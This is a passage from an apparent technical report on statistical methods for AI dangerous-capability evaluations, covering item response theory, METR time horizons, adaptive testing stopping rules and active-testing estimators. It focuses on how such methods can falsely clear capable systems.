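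One response is to drop these items, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did with every item on which all their systems got the same result. That is reasonable for comparing existing systems, but in a dangerous-capability test it may remove the tasks that define the threshold.

The other response is to keep these items and add a prior on difficulty. This makes the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends heavily on the prior. Suppose 30 systems, all with an ability of 0, fail an item under the 1PL. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most probable difficulty is 2.4. With a standard deviation of 2, it is 3.5. Both standard deviations are within the range of 1 to 2 that Stanford AIMS Lab lists as standard. From the same data, the predicted success rate for a new system with an ability of 2 is 39% under the first prior and 18% under the second.

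A third approach is to predict difficulty from the task itself. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) predicts the difficulty of coding tasks from the problem statement, the surrounding code, the tests and a reference solution. The method outperformed a simple baseline on held-out tasks. But it must be trained on tasks whose difficulty is already known, and the relationship between a task's features and its difficulty may not hold for tasks harder than any that a system has solved.

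### When one number cannot describe a system

Standard IRT assumes that a single ability explains success on every item. Heron shows how this assumption can fail. The strongest elicitation method raises Heron's success rate from 90% to 97% on known flaws and from 30% to 70% on new ones, gains of 1.3 and 1.7 logits. Under the 1PL, gains of that size would raise its success rate on network takeovers from 2% to between 7% and 10%. The actual rate is 40%, a gain of 3.5 logits.

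The 2PL model could fit these figures by giving network takeovers two to three times the discrimination of the other tasks. But the figures would look the same if the better tools had improved a separate skill, such as keeping track of a long attack. With only two elicitation methods, the evaluator can't tell which explanation is right.

Factor analysis tests how many separate abilities are needed to explain the correlations between scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied it to their eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained 47% of the variance in systems' abilities and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. These are mostly tendencies rather than skills, so the result does not show how many abilities are needed to explain scores on a cyber or biology test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level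 Data Releases* (2026) recommends a similar analysis of individual items, which can also show whether a benchmark partly measures formatting quirks or leaked answers.

Multidimensional IRT models each system as having several abilities. In the compensatory form, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising a person by voice when the image is poor. Many attacks don't allow this kind of compensation, because an agent that can't get past the first login gains nothing from skill at later steps. A system that lacks one skill may fail every attack, then succeed often after an update adds that skill, even if its average ability barely changes. A negative capability claim based on a single ability would not show how close such a system was to the threshold.

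### Independence and monotonicity

IRT also assumes local independence, meaning that once ability and difficulty are known, the result of one trial gives no information about another. Repeated runs of the same task often violate this assumption. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined data on 26 AI systems and 228 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. They found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

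METR's 228 tasks also belong to only 79 families, so Nguyen and Fithian add a shared effect for each family and a correlation between repeated runs, much like the intraclass correlation ρ. This accounts for the dependence but makes the model harder to fit.

Monotonicity is the assumption that a more able system is at least as likely to succeed on every item. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) checks it by counting how often a stronger system does worse than a weaker one on the same item, and accepts a benchmark if this happens in at most 30% of comparisons. All the benchmarks it examines pass, but the limit is generous. If each system attempted each item once and every result were a coin toss, the supposedly stronger system would do worse in only 25% of comparisons.

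Combining benchmarks can break monotonicity even if each one satisfies it. In the data from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, systems that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Refusals can also break monotonicity in a dangerous-capability test, because a grader who counts them as failures may score a highly capable system below a weaker, more compliant one.

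### When old difficulties no longer apply

An evaluator who reuses difficulty estimates from earlier systems assumes that the items are as hard for the new system as they were for earlier systems of the same ability. This assumption fails, for example, if the new system saw solutions to hard items during training. Its successes on those items will then inflate its estimated ability. If the evaluator wants to show that the system lacks a capability, this error is on the safe side because it makes clearance less likely.

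Leaks in the calibration data are more dangerous. If earlier systems had seen the answers to some items, those items will look easier than they are relative to items that did not leak. A new system that has not seen the answers will then seem less able than it is when it fails them. Training methods can also shift relative difficulty. A system trained heavily on long tasks may do better on them than its results on short tasks suggest, so a test made mostly of short tasks would underestimate its ability.

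An evaluator can detect such shifts by recalibrating the items on recent systems and checking whether their order of difficulty has changed. This is hardest for the most advanced systems because there are few of them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that items that are informative now may not be informative for future models.

### Is the test-taker the model or the agent?

A language model attempts an agent task with the help of agent software, or a scaffold, which gives it tools and prompts and decides when it may retry. Ge and colleagues split the ability of the combination into two parts:

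θ = ability of the model + ability of the agent software.

This would let an evaluator predict the result of an untested pairing. Bulut added a third term for how well a particular model and scaffold work together, and estimated how much of the variation in ability came from each term.

| Data | Model | Agent software | Particular pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
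| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared with only one scaffold, which makes it hard to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. The second row covers only models and scaffolds that each appeared in several combinations, but with ten of each, the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done in a computer terminal, has more overlap between models and scaffolds and gives a similar result. In these data, the model matters much more than the scaffold, which contradicts Stanford AIMS Lab's claim that agent performance depends on the scaffold as much as the model.

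The pairing of model and scaffold still matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best score, 53%, with one company's scaffold, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with it, compared with 38% to 39% with two others. For SWE-bench pairings that were new to the analysis, predicted scores were off by an average of 7.4 percentage points, no better than using the model's average score with other software. Even scores for repeated submissions with the same labels differed by more than measurement error could explain, perhaps because of different software versions or numbers of attempts.

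Even if agent software has a small effect on average, the best software can have a large one. New software raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on buffer-overflow flaws from 5% to 71%, a gain of 3.8 logits, compared with a typical difference of about 0.9 logits between scaffolds in Bulut's overlapping SWE-bench runs. The benchmarks are not directly comparable, but the example suggests that an evaluator should treat the model, its agent software and its computing budget together as the test-taker.

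### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR avoids estimating difficulty from earlier systems' results by using the time that skilled people need for each task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the resulting measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks that a system is predicted to complete half the time. If h is the horizon and t the human time, then

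p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a).

This is the 2PL with ability equal to ln h and difficulty equal to ln t, except that METR fits a separate slope a for each system instead of for each item. METR (2026) also gives the horizon for other success rates p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/a). With a slope of 1, a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

Using human completion time to measure difficulty gives a known difficulty even to tasks no AI system has solved, provided that people can complete them. But this works only if human time is a good substitute for difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship between the two without assuming its shape. They found that difficulty rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. An increase in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is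 therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

Tasks of the same length also vary widely in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks near GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the system always succeeded on about a third, never on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR expects horizons to differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so a horizon on software tasks does not measure ability in biology.

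The newest estimates come from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), for which METR added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

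METR needed new tasks because its previous set had become too easy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours from that set were unreliable.

The intervals widen because tasks that are very easy for a system provide little Fisher information about its ability. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and the slope is 1. A system with a 64-hour horizon would pass 80% of them, and one with a 256-hour horizon would pass 94%. On one-hour tasks, both would pass at least 98%. The first system would pass all of ten 16-hour tasks 11% of the time, and the second 55% of the time, so even a perfect score would only weakly distinguish them. If a system passes every task, the results set no upper limit on its horizon,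 just as they set no upper limit on the difficulty of an item that every system fails.

Results for recent systems are also more sensitive to how the data are analyzed. When METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March 2026, its estimated time horizons for recent systems fell by up to 20%. METR reports a smaller effect on earlier systems.

Human completion times add further uncertainty. About four people usually attempted each task, and METR averaged the successful times, but for 29% of tasks it used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra notes that such estimates are more common for long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by 14%, and that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changes by less than 10%, so the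 trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but the 95% interval extended to 66 hours. At that confidence level, the results could not have ruled out a horizon above a 40-hour threshold.

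## Computerized adaptive testing and its stopping rules

An evaluator who knows how difficult each task is can skip the tasks that a system would almost certainly pass or fail. Computerized adaptive testing (CAT) automates this. After every answer, the software updates its estimate of the test-taker's ability and picks an item that is informative at that estimate. The GRE and the GMAT, two American admission tests for graduate study, have used CAT. For a claim that a system lacks a capability, the rule that ends the test matters more than the rule that picks the items, because some common stopping rules lead evaluators to clear dangerous systems far more often than the stated confidence level implies.

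### The testing loop

An adaptive test repeats the same few steps:

1. The software starts from a provisional ability, usually 0, the average of the calibration group.
2. It calculates each unused item's Fisher information at the current estimate and gives the system one of the most informative items.
3. A grader scores the answer.
4. The software re-estimates the ability from all the answers so far and calculates a standard error.
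5. If the results meet the stopping rule, the test ends. If not, the software returns to step 2.

Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1, and the evaluator's prior for the system's ability is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first item has a difficulty of 0. If the system fails it, the most probable ability drops to −0.40, so the second item has a difficulty of −0.40. If the system passes that item, the estimate rises to −0.07, and if it then fails an item of difficulty −0.07, the estimate falls to −0.35. After these three answers, the standard error has dropped from 1 to 0.76. The estimate changes less as answers accumulate, and the items settle near the difficulty at which the system passes half of them. Even a weak system therefore passes about half its items, and its ability estimate is low because those items were easy, not because it failed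 a long run of them.

The software uses a prior because a record of only failures or only successes gives no finite maximum-likelihood estimate of ability. *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (Chang and Ying, 2009) avoids a prior by making the items easier after each failure until the first success, or harder after each success until the first failure. A prior is more convenient, but it lowers the estimates of very capable systems. The prior in the example carries as much information as four perfectly matched items. If the test stops at a standard error of 0.5, a quarter of the information comes from the prior, and a system with a true ability of 3 will get an estimate of about 2.25 on average. An evaluator who wants to show that a system is weak should leave the prior out of the final estimate or centre it at the threshold.

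### When the standard error can be trusted

In an adaptive test, earlier answers determine which items come later, so the usual proof that estimates follow a bell curve does not apply. Chang and Ying prove that if each Rasch item's difficulty is matched to the latest ability estimate, the estimate converges on the true ability. For large n, the error after n items follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2/√n. The evaluator would get the same precision by knowing the true ability from the start and matching every item to it. If the item bank only has certain difficulties, the result still holds with a somewhat larger standard error.

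The proof assumes that the IRT model is correct and that the evaluator knows every item's true parameters. The bank must also keep supplying items of suitable difficulty, and under the two-parameter model each item's discrimination must stay between two fixed positive limits. Without a lower limit, the items can become so uninformative that the standard error never falls below a certain value, no matter how long the test runs.

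Without an upper limit on item discrimination, the ability estimate can remain wrong however long the test runs. In Chang and Ying's counterexample, each item is much more discriminating than the last. A system that fails the early items can pass every later one and still have an estimate more than one unit below its true ability, because an answer to a very discriminating item moves the estimate very little. No real bank contains such a sequence, but highly discriminating items are risky early in any test. An item with a discrimination of 3 provides nine times as much information as one with a discrimination of 1 if the difficulty of both matches the system's ability, but only a fifth as much if both are two units off. Chang and Ying therefore favour saving highly discriminating items until the estimate has stabilised.

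Evaluators have only estimates of the item parameters. According to research that Suen (2022) reviews in *A Comparison of Item Selection Methods and Stopping Rules*, favouring items with overestimated discrimination can overstate the precision of ability estimates by as much as 40%, and a test that stops at a set standard error then ends too soon.

Chang and Ying's theorems also describe tests whose length does not depend on the answers. Whether they are a good guide to a test that stops early depends on the stopping rule.

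### Stopping at a set length or precision

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of items. The cost is predictable and the theorems apply, but the precision varies from system to system. A standard-error threshold gives every system the same nominal precision but lets the test length vary. A perfectly matched Rasch item provides 0.25 units of information. From this, Linacre (2006), in *Computer Adaptive Tests (CAT), Item Selection, Standard Errors and Stopping Rules*, calculates that a test needs at least 16 items for a standard error of 0.5, 45 for 0.3, 100 for 0.2 and 400 for 0.1. Tests for people often use easier items, which candidates pass 70% or 80% of the time, to avoid discouraging them. This makes the test about 20% or 60% longer, respectively, and AI evaluators have no reason to use easier items.

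Checking the standard error after every item does little harm. When items are well matched to the system's ability, the standard error depends mostly on how many items the system has attempted, so the test ends at nearly the same point whatever the system answers.

But if the bank has no items near the system's ability, the test may use up the whole bank without reaching the threshold. A minimum-information rule prevents this by ending the test once no remaining item would provide more than a set amount of information at the current ability estimate. Suppose the hardest items are two units below the system's ability and have a discrimination of 1. Each provides 0.105 units of information, so reaching a standard error of 0.3 would take 106 items instead of 45. The rule skips most of those items, but the evaluator then learns little except that the system is too capable for the bank, and should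 not clear the system.

### Placing a system below a cut

To claim that a system lacks a capability, an evaluator needs to determine whether its ability is below a threshold, called the cut. This can take far fewer items than estimating the ability precisely, because the evaluator can stop testing once the system is clearly above or below the cut. Under the rule that Suen credits to Kingsbury and Weiss, the software calculates a confidence interval for the ability after every item and stops the test once the whole interval is above or below the cut.

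With perfectly matched Rasch items, a one-sided 95% upper bound is 1.645 × 2/√n above the estimate after n items. The bound falls below the cut after 11 items if the estimate is one unit below the cut, and after 44 items if it is half a unit below. Linacre uses two-sided intervals, which require 16 and 62 items.

These numbers assume that the estimate equals the true ability. In practice the estimate will be too high about half the time, so a system whose true ability is one unit below the cut has only about a 50% chance of being cleared after 11 items. A fixed-length test has to be about three times as long to have a better chance of clearing it.

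| True distance below the cut | Items needed if the estimate is exactly right | Items needed for a 90% chance of clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 11 | 35 |
| 0.5 units | 44 | 138 |
| 0.25 units | 174 | 549 |

Checking the interval after every item raises the error rate, as repeated checks do in any test. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the rate of false rejections for 50 checks. Half of these errors would be in the dangerous direction, toward clearing the system, so a system exactly at the cut would have a roughly 9% to 16% chance of being cleared within 50 items. A two-sided 95% interval is supposed to limit that chance to 2.5%.

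Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Reckase adapted to IRT in 1983, avoids this problem. The evaluator compares two abilities, one on each side of the cut. The range between them is the indifference region, where test designers accept either verdict.

Suppose the two abilities are one unit apart, and every item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty halfway between them. A system at the upper ability passes 62% of these items, and one at the lower ability passes 38%. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower ability by 1.65, and each success divides it by 1.65. With α at 5% and β at 10%, the test clears a system once it has six more failures than successes and flags it once it has five more successes than failures. A system at the lower ability takes 21 items on average, compared with about 35 for a fixed-length test. The test falsely clears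 a system at the upper ability 4.6% of the time and falsely flags one at the lower ability 7.8% of the time.

This test clears a system in the middle of the indifference region 45% of the time. Exams for people usually have their pass mark in the middle of the region, because misjudging a borderline candidate does little harm. A safety evaluator should instead put the capability threshold at the upper end, so that α applies to every system at or above the threshold.

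Six straight failures are enough for clearance here, but a 10% threshold on a single kind of task requires at least 29 straight failures. The general minimum still applies, but it is much lower for items that a dangerous system would usually pass. If the concern is a 10% success rate on network takeovers, the evaluator can test easier tasks and use the IRT curve to link the two. A system one unit below that threshold would succeed at 3.9% of takeovers, and showing this directly, with the same error limits, would take about 150 takeover attempts. The adaptive test needs 21 items on average because it assumes that the curve holds across nearly three units of difficulty. This assumption failed for Heron, whose takeover rate rose far more under the strongest elicitation method than its results on easier tasks predicted.

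### What happens at the maximum length

Most adaptive tests have a maximum length, and a system that reaches it is commonly given whichever verdict its likelihood ratio is closer to. Bartroff, Finkelman and Lai (2011), in *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing*, warn that this can raise the error rates substantially. If the SPRT above must end by the 20th item, and the evaluator clears every undecided system that has failed more items than it has passed, the probability of false clearance rises from 4.6% to 9.1%. If the evaluator instead clears none of the undecided systems, the probability falls to 2.8%, but false alarms become more common.

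The SPRT is also slower than necessary for very weak systems, because it compares the same two abilities even when the answers suggest an ability far below both. Thompson and, independently, Bartroff and colleagues proposed a generalized likelihood ratio (GLR), which replaces the fixed lower ability with whichever ability fits the answers best. This ratio is at least as large as the SPRT's, so Wald's limits no longer guarantee the error rates. Thompson kept those limits anyway, while Bartroff and colleagues recalculated them.

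In the version by Bartroff and colleagues, the evaluator first chooses a maximum length and works out which ability a fixed test of that length could just distinguish from the threshold. For 35 matched items, with α at 5% and β at 10%, that ability is about one unit below the threshold. The software can then stop early, clearing the system if the best-fitting ability explains the answers much better than the threshold does, or flagging it if the best-fitting ability explains them much better than the lower ability does. A separate limit determines the verdict at the maximum length. The evaluator sets all three limits by simulation or numerical calculation, allotting between a third and a half of α to early clearances and the rest to final ones. Bartroff and colleagues prove that, as the permitted error rates approach zero, no test with the same constraints is appreciably shorter on average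 at any ability.

Finkelman's stochastic curtailment ends a test when the final verdict is unlikely to change. In the original version, testing stops early with a clearance only if a system at the upper end of the indifference region, given the same results so far, would have at least a 95% chance of being cleared at the maximum length. At least 95% of the systems at that ability level that are cleared early would therefore have been cleared by the full test, so stopping early raises a 5% probability of false clearance to at most 5/0.95 = 5.3%. Finkelman later proposed calculating the chance at the system's current estimated ability instead. This shortens tests further but removes the 5.3% limit, because a system that is unlucky on its first ten items gets a low ability estimate, which is then used to predict its remaining results.

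Suen compared these rules on simulated test-takers, with a maximum of 50 items and two or three cuts.

| Stopping rule | Average items | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| SPRT | 26.2 | 91.0% |
| SPRT with original curtailment | 24.1 | 91.0% |
| GLR | 22.8 | 90.9% |
| GLR with curtailment at the estimated ability | 18.6 | 89.6% |

Suen considers the last combination the best balance of length and accuracy, which may be true for an exam. But a safety evaluator needs the probability of falsely clearing a model at the threshold. The overall percentage of correct verdicts doesn't give that, because it averages over test-takers of many abilities and counts both kinds of error equally. Among test-takers clustered around one of the two cuts, only 77.5% of verdicts were correct.

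The average test length varied by less than one item whether items were chosen to be informative at the cut, at the estimated ability, or at a weighted combination of cuts. An evaluator who only needs a verdict can therefore keep most of the reduction in test length with a simpler test that always draws items near the cut.

### Adaptive tests of AI systems

Most adaptive tests of AI systems are designed to reproduce a benchmark's results with fewer items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calibrated five benchmarks on results from more than 3,000 language models. Its test, ATLAS, picks each item at random from the five most informative ones to avoid relying too heavily on the same kinds of item. It stops once the standard error falls to a set limit, but always uses at least 30 items and at most 500.

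On HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, ATLAS with a standard-error limit of 0.1 used an average of 41 of about 5,600 items. Its ability estimates differed from the full-bank estimates by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 perfectly matched items with a discrimination of 1, so the 41 items must have had an estimated discrimination of about 3 or more. Estimates that high are often too high. If the standard error had been right and the errors had followed a bell curve, the average difference would have been about 0.08, half the observed difference. Part of the gap may be because Li and colleagues used different estimation methods for the short and full tests. On another benchmark, TruthfulQA, the average difference was only 0.064.

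Li and colleagues also checked whether old calibrations work for new models. On ARC, a set of science questions, they calibrated the items on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, and the average difference rose from 0.084 to 0.126. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities always face this problem, because the system they most need to test is newer than the ones they used for calibration.

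Zheng, Jiang and colleagues encountered the shortage of hard items in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They tested 38 models on a secret bank of 2,815 medical questions calibrated on more than 40,000 Chinese medical students, and stopped each test at a standard error of 0.3. The models needed 37 questions on average, and the average testing time fell from nearly seven hours to about eight minutes. But OpenAI's o1, the most capable model, needed 73 questions, about three times as many as some mid-ranked models. Its estimated ability was 2.25, above the hardest question's difficulty of 1.44, so it answered 90% of its questions correctly and each answer provided little information.

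Fluid Benchmarking, which Hofmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a fixed number of items. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method relies on items calibrated on 102 language models and follows a model's progress during its initial training. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* applied the method to six safety benchmarks and measured how closely the adaptive test's ranking of ten held-out models matched the full benchmark's ranking.

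| Benchmark | Items used | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 (adversarial prompts) | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| WMDP-Bio (knowledge relevant to biological weapons) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, random selection took about 556 items to reach a correlation of 0.90, while the adaptive method had not reached it after 3,000. On WMDP-Bio, the benchmark closest to a dangerous-capability test, adaptive selection was only slightly better than random, perhaps because just 19 models were available to calibrate its 1,273 items.

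Success-or-failure scoring discards partial progress, such as how far an agent got through a long attack. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extend adaptive testing to scores anywhere between 0 and 1. They use the Rasch curve for the expected score μ and assume that actual scores vary around it in a bell curve with variance kμ(1 − μ). They estimate k from earlier results. Noisier scores have a larger k and require more items. They applied this method to tasks such as summarizing and translating, but not to agents.

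The stopping rule of Balkır and colleagues compares models with each other instead of with a cut score. Testing continues until the order of every pair of neighbours in the ranking reaches 95% confidence or the budget runs out, and any undecided pairs count as ties. With about 2% of the items, the order was correct for 99% of the pairs that reached 95% confidence, but 51% of pairs were tied, compared with 26% in the full evaluation. Balkır and colleagues note that the 95% applies to each pair separately, so with five models the chance of at least one wrong order could reach 18%. They do not correct for checking the confidence after every item.

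### Agreement with the item bank and coverage of the true ability

These studies mostly measure agreement, which is how closely a short test reproduces the result of a long one. Balkır and colleagues state that their target is the ranking from the full evaluation, not the models' underlying ability. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, by Truong, Tu and colleagues, describes adaptive testing built into the evaluation software HELM and treats the ability estimated from all questions as the truth. A safety claim instead needs coverage, meaning that a 95% interval should contain the true ability at least 95% of the time, including when that ability is at the threshold.

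Ability estimates can correlate strongly with true ability even when their confidence intervals miss it too often. In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, stopping at a standard error of 0.5 gave estimates that had a correlation of 0.96 with true ability, but the typical error was 0.72. If the errors were normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval would have contained the true ability only about 82% of the time. The correlation was high because the simulated abilities ranged from −3.5 to 3.5, a wide spread relative to the errors. The prior probably explains most of the excess error, since it pulls estimates of extreme abilities towards the average.

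Rankings are no better as evidence of precision. Zheng and colleagues report that their adaptive test ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full bank, and attribute this to clear gaps between groups of models. But 20 of the 37 neighbouring pairs differed by 0.05 or less in the full-bank estimates, while the adaptive estimates were typically off by 0.15. Errors of that size should have swapped at least eight of those pairs, so evaluators should not expect to repeat the perfect match.

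Agreement between the short and long tests also cannot rule out faults they share, such as weak elicitation, refusals or items that measure the wrong skill.

An evaluator can measure some of the missing coverage by extending a parameter-recovery study. After re-estimating the item parameters from simulated results, they run the complete adaptive test on thousands of simulated systems exactly at the threshold. The share that the test clears estimates its false clearance rate, including the effects of calibration error and repeated checks. Since any recovery study assumes that the IRT curve is correct, the evaluator should repeat it with other plausible curves.

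Zheng and colleagues describe their test as a tool for efficient measurement, not safety clearance, because a model can answer complex questions correctly while missing basic safety knowledge. They suggest adding a set of safety questions that every model must attempt, whatever its estimated ability. In a dangerous-capability test, the required items would be the tasks that define the threshold, which an adaptive test might otherwise never give to a system that looks weak.

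## Estimating an average score from adaptively chosen tasks

The accuracy of an ability estimate from an adaptive test depends on how accurate the underlying IRT curve is. An evaluator who does not trust the curve can still choose tasks adaptively by estimating a simpler quantity: the score the system would get by attempting every task in a fixed pool once. The guarantee then relies on the probabilities with which the evaluator randomly draws tasks, which they know exactly, and requires no model of how ability and difficulty are related.

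### Correcting for the chance of selection

Suppose a pool has four tasks. The system would pass tasks A and B and fail C and D, so its true score is 50%. On each draw, the evaluator picks a task at random but favours the ones they expect to be hard, giving A a 10% chance, B 20%, C 30% and D 40%. The system then has a 30% chance of passing each draw, so the raw average settles at 30%, however many draws the evaluator makes. In a dangerous-capability test, this bias would make the system look safer than it is.

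Inverse-probability weighting removes the bias by giving more weight to results on tasks that the evaluator was less likely to draw. If the pool has N tasks and the evaluator draws a task with probability q, the estimate from that draw is

result / (N × q),

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A success on A counts as 1/(4 × 0.1) = 2.5, and a success on B as 1.25. The average estimate is 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.5, which is the true score. This works for any pool because q cancels out: it is both the chance of drawing the task and the number the result is divided by.

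The evaluator may change the tasks' selection probabilities after every result, as long as they set the new ones before the next draw, record them, and give every task some chance. Most computerized adaptive tests break the last condition. A test that always picks the most informative item gives the others no chance, and even ATLAS, which picks at random from the top five, excludes the rest of the bank at each step.

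*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses a refined version of these weights for tasks drawn without repetition. It points out that a plain random sample is also unbiased, so the only benefit adaptive choice can offer is a less noisy estimate.

### Using predictions without having to trust them

Weighting alone is very noisy. In the example, a single draw gives an estimate of 0%, 125% or 250%. The evaluator can reduce the noise by first predicting the system's chance of success on every task, for instance from the results of earlier models, and then using the draws only to correct the predictions:

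estimate = average prediction + (result − prediction for the drawn task) / (N × q).

The table shows the estimate from each possible draw. The good predictions are 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% for tasks A to D, and the bad predictions are the same numbers in reverse order.

| Task drawn | Chance | Result | No predictions | Good predictions | Bad predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | success | 250% | 75% | 275% |
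| B | 20% | success | 125% | 75% | 150% |
| C | 30% | failure | 0% | 33% | −17% |
| D | 40% | failure | 0% | 44% | −6% |
| Average estimate | | | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Typical error (percentage points) | | | 83 | 17 | 98 |

The estimate is right on average in every column, but good predictions cut the typical error to a fifth and bad ones increase it. Bad predictions therefore require more trials, whereas a wrong IRT curve can bias an ability estimate however long the test runs.

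*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines weighting and predictions in this way. The savings vary considerably between methods. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses a second model's uncertainty to decide which tasks to draw more often, and reports needing 22.9% fewer expert annotations on average for the same precision.

### Factorized Active Querying

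Testing can be reduced more when many earlier models have attempted the same tasks. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) introduces Factorized Active Querying (FAQ) for this situation. FAQ describes each model and each question by a short list of numbers and predicts success from how well the two lists match, much like IRT with several abilities. It updates the new model's numbers after every answer. At first it favours questions that will improve the predictions, and later those whose results are hardest to predict.

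If the true success rates were known, the least noisy estimate would come from drawing each question with probability proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on that question. A question the model passes half the time would then come up 3.6 times as often as one it passes 2% of the time. FAQ also spreads 5% of the probability evenly over the pool, so that no question's chance of being drawn falls too close to zero.

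Wu and colleagues trained FAQ on about 2,200 older models and tested it on 2,200 newer ones. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 questions, 1,500 questions chosen by FAQ gave an interval as narrow as about 7,500 random ones would. This fivefold saving required a complete record of the older models' answers. With 0.1% of the record, the advantage was small, and on a benchmark with no record, matching FAQ's interval took at most 1.32 times as many random questions. According to *Are We Testing Too Much?*, the benefit of historical results may also shrink when a new model is much stronger than its predecessors. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often have a new benchmark and an unusually strong model, so their savings will probably be near the low end of this range.

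FAQ computes its interval with a method that Wu and colleagues call Pro-Active Inference. The method relies on a bell-curve approximation, and its intervals are valid when the number of questions is fixed in advance. In their tests, the 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time. A guarantee without the approximation is much harder to get, because a result on a rarely drawn question can count up to 20 times as much as it would in a uniform sample. A standard bound that allows for this gives an interval of ±157 percentage points after 1,200 questions.

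The approximation fails badly when successes are rare. A follow-up paper, *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026), revised the method so that it never draws the same item twice and tested it on eight datasets. One contained 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. When the method checked 2.5% of the transactions, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate only 64.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for uniform random sampling. The prediction model had given 39 of the frauds a fraud probability below 1%, so the method seldom checked them. When it missed all 39, its estimate of the fraud rate was too low and its interval was too narrow.

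A capability that earlier models lacked would cause the same problem, and the error would make the model more likely to be cleared. An evaluator who expects few successes should draw tasks uniformly and use the exact Clopper–Pearson bound.

### Why predictions cannot lower the minimum

Even with perfect statistical accounting, FAQ could not clear a system after fewer straight failures than random sampling requires. An evaluator who wants to show that the average over a large pool is below 10% might clear a system after n straight failures. If a system can do a tenth of the tasks, scattered at random through the pool, it has about a 0.9^n chance of failing all n tasks, whichever ones the evaluator picks. A guarantee that does not depend on the predictions has to cover this system too, so at 95% confidence it needs at least 29 straight failures, the same number as a simple random sample.

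FAQ's fivefold saving applies to measuring a middling score precisely, where random sampling takes thousands of questions.

### CELEUS and stopping at any time

*CELEUS* (2026) does not require fixing the number of tasks in advance. It runs an e-process against each possible pool average, using a weighted estimate like the one above, and the evaluator can stop as soon as the resulting interval is narrow enough. In the main experiments, the predictions are based on the tested model's uncertainty about each of its answers, and a smaller language model's answers help decide which tasks to grade. Once a task is graded, its result replaces its prediction.

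The table gives the median number of graded answers needed for an interval five percentage points wide.

| Benchmark | Pool size | Random choice, standard e-process | Random choice, CELEUS calculation, no predictions | Full CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

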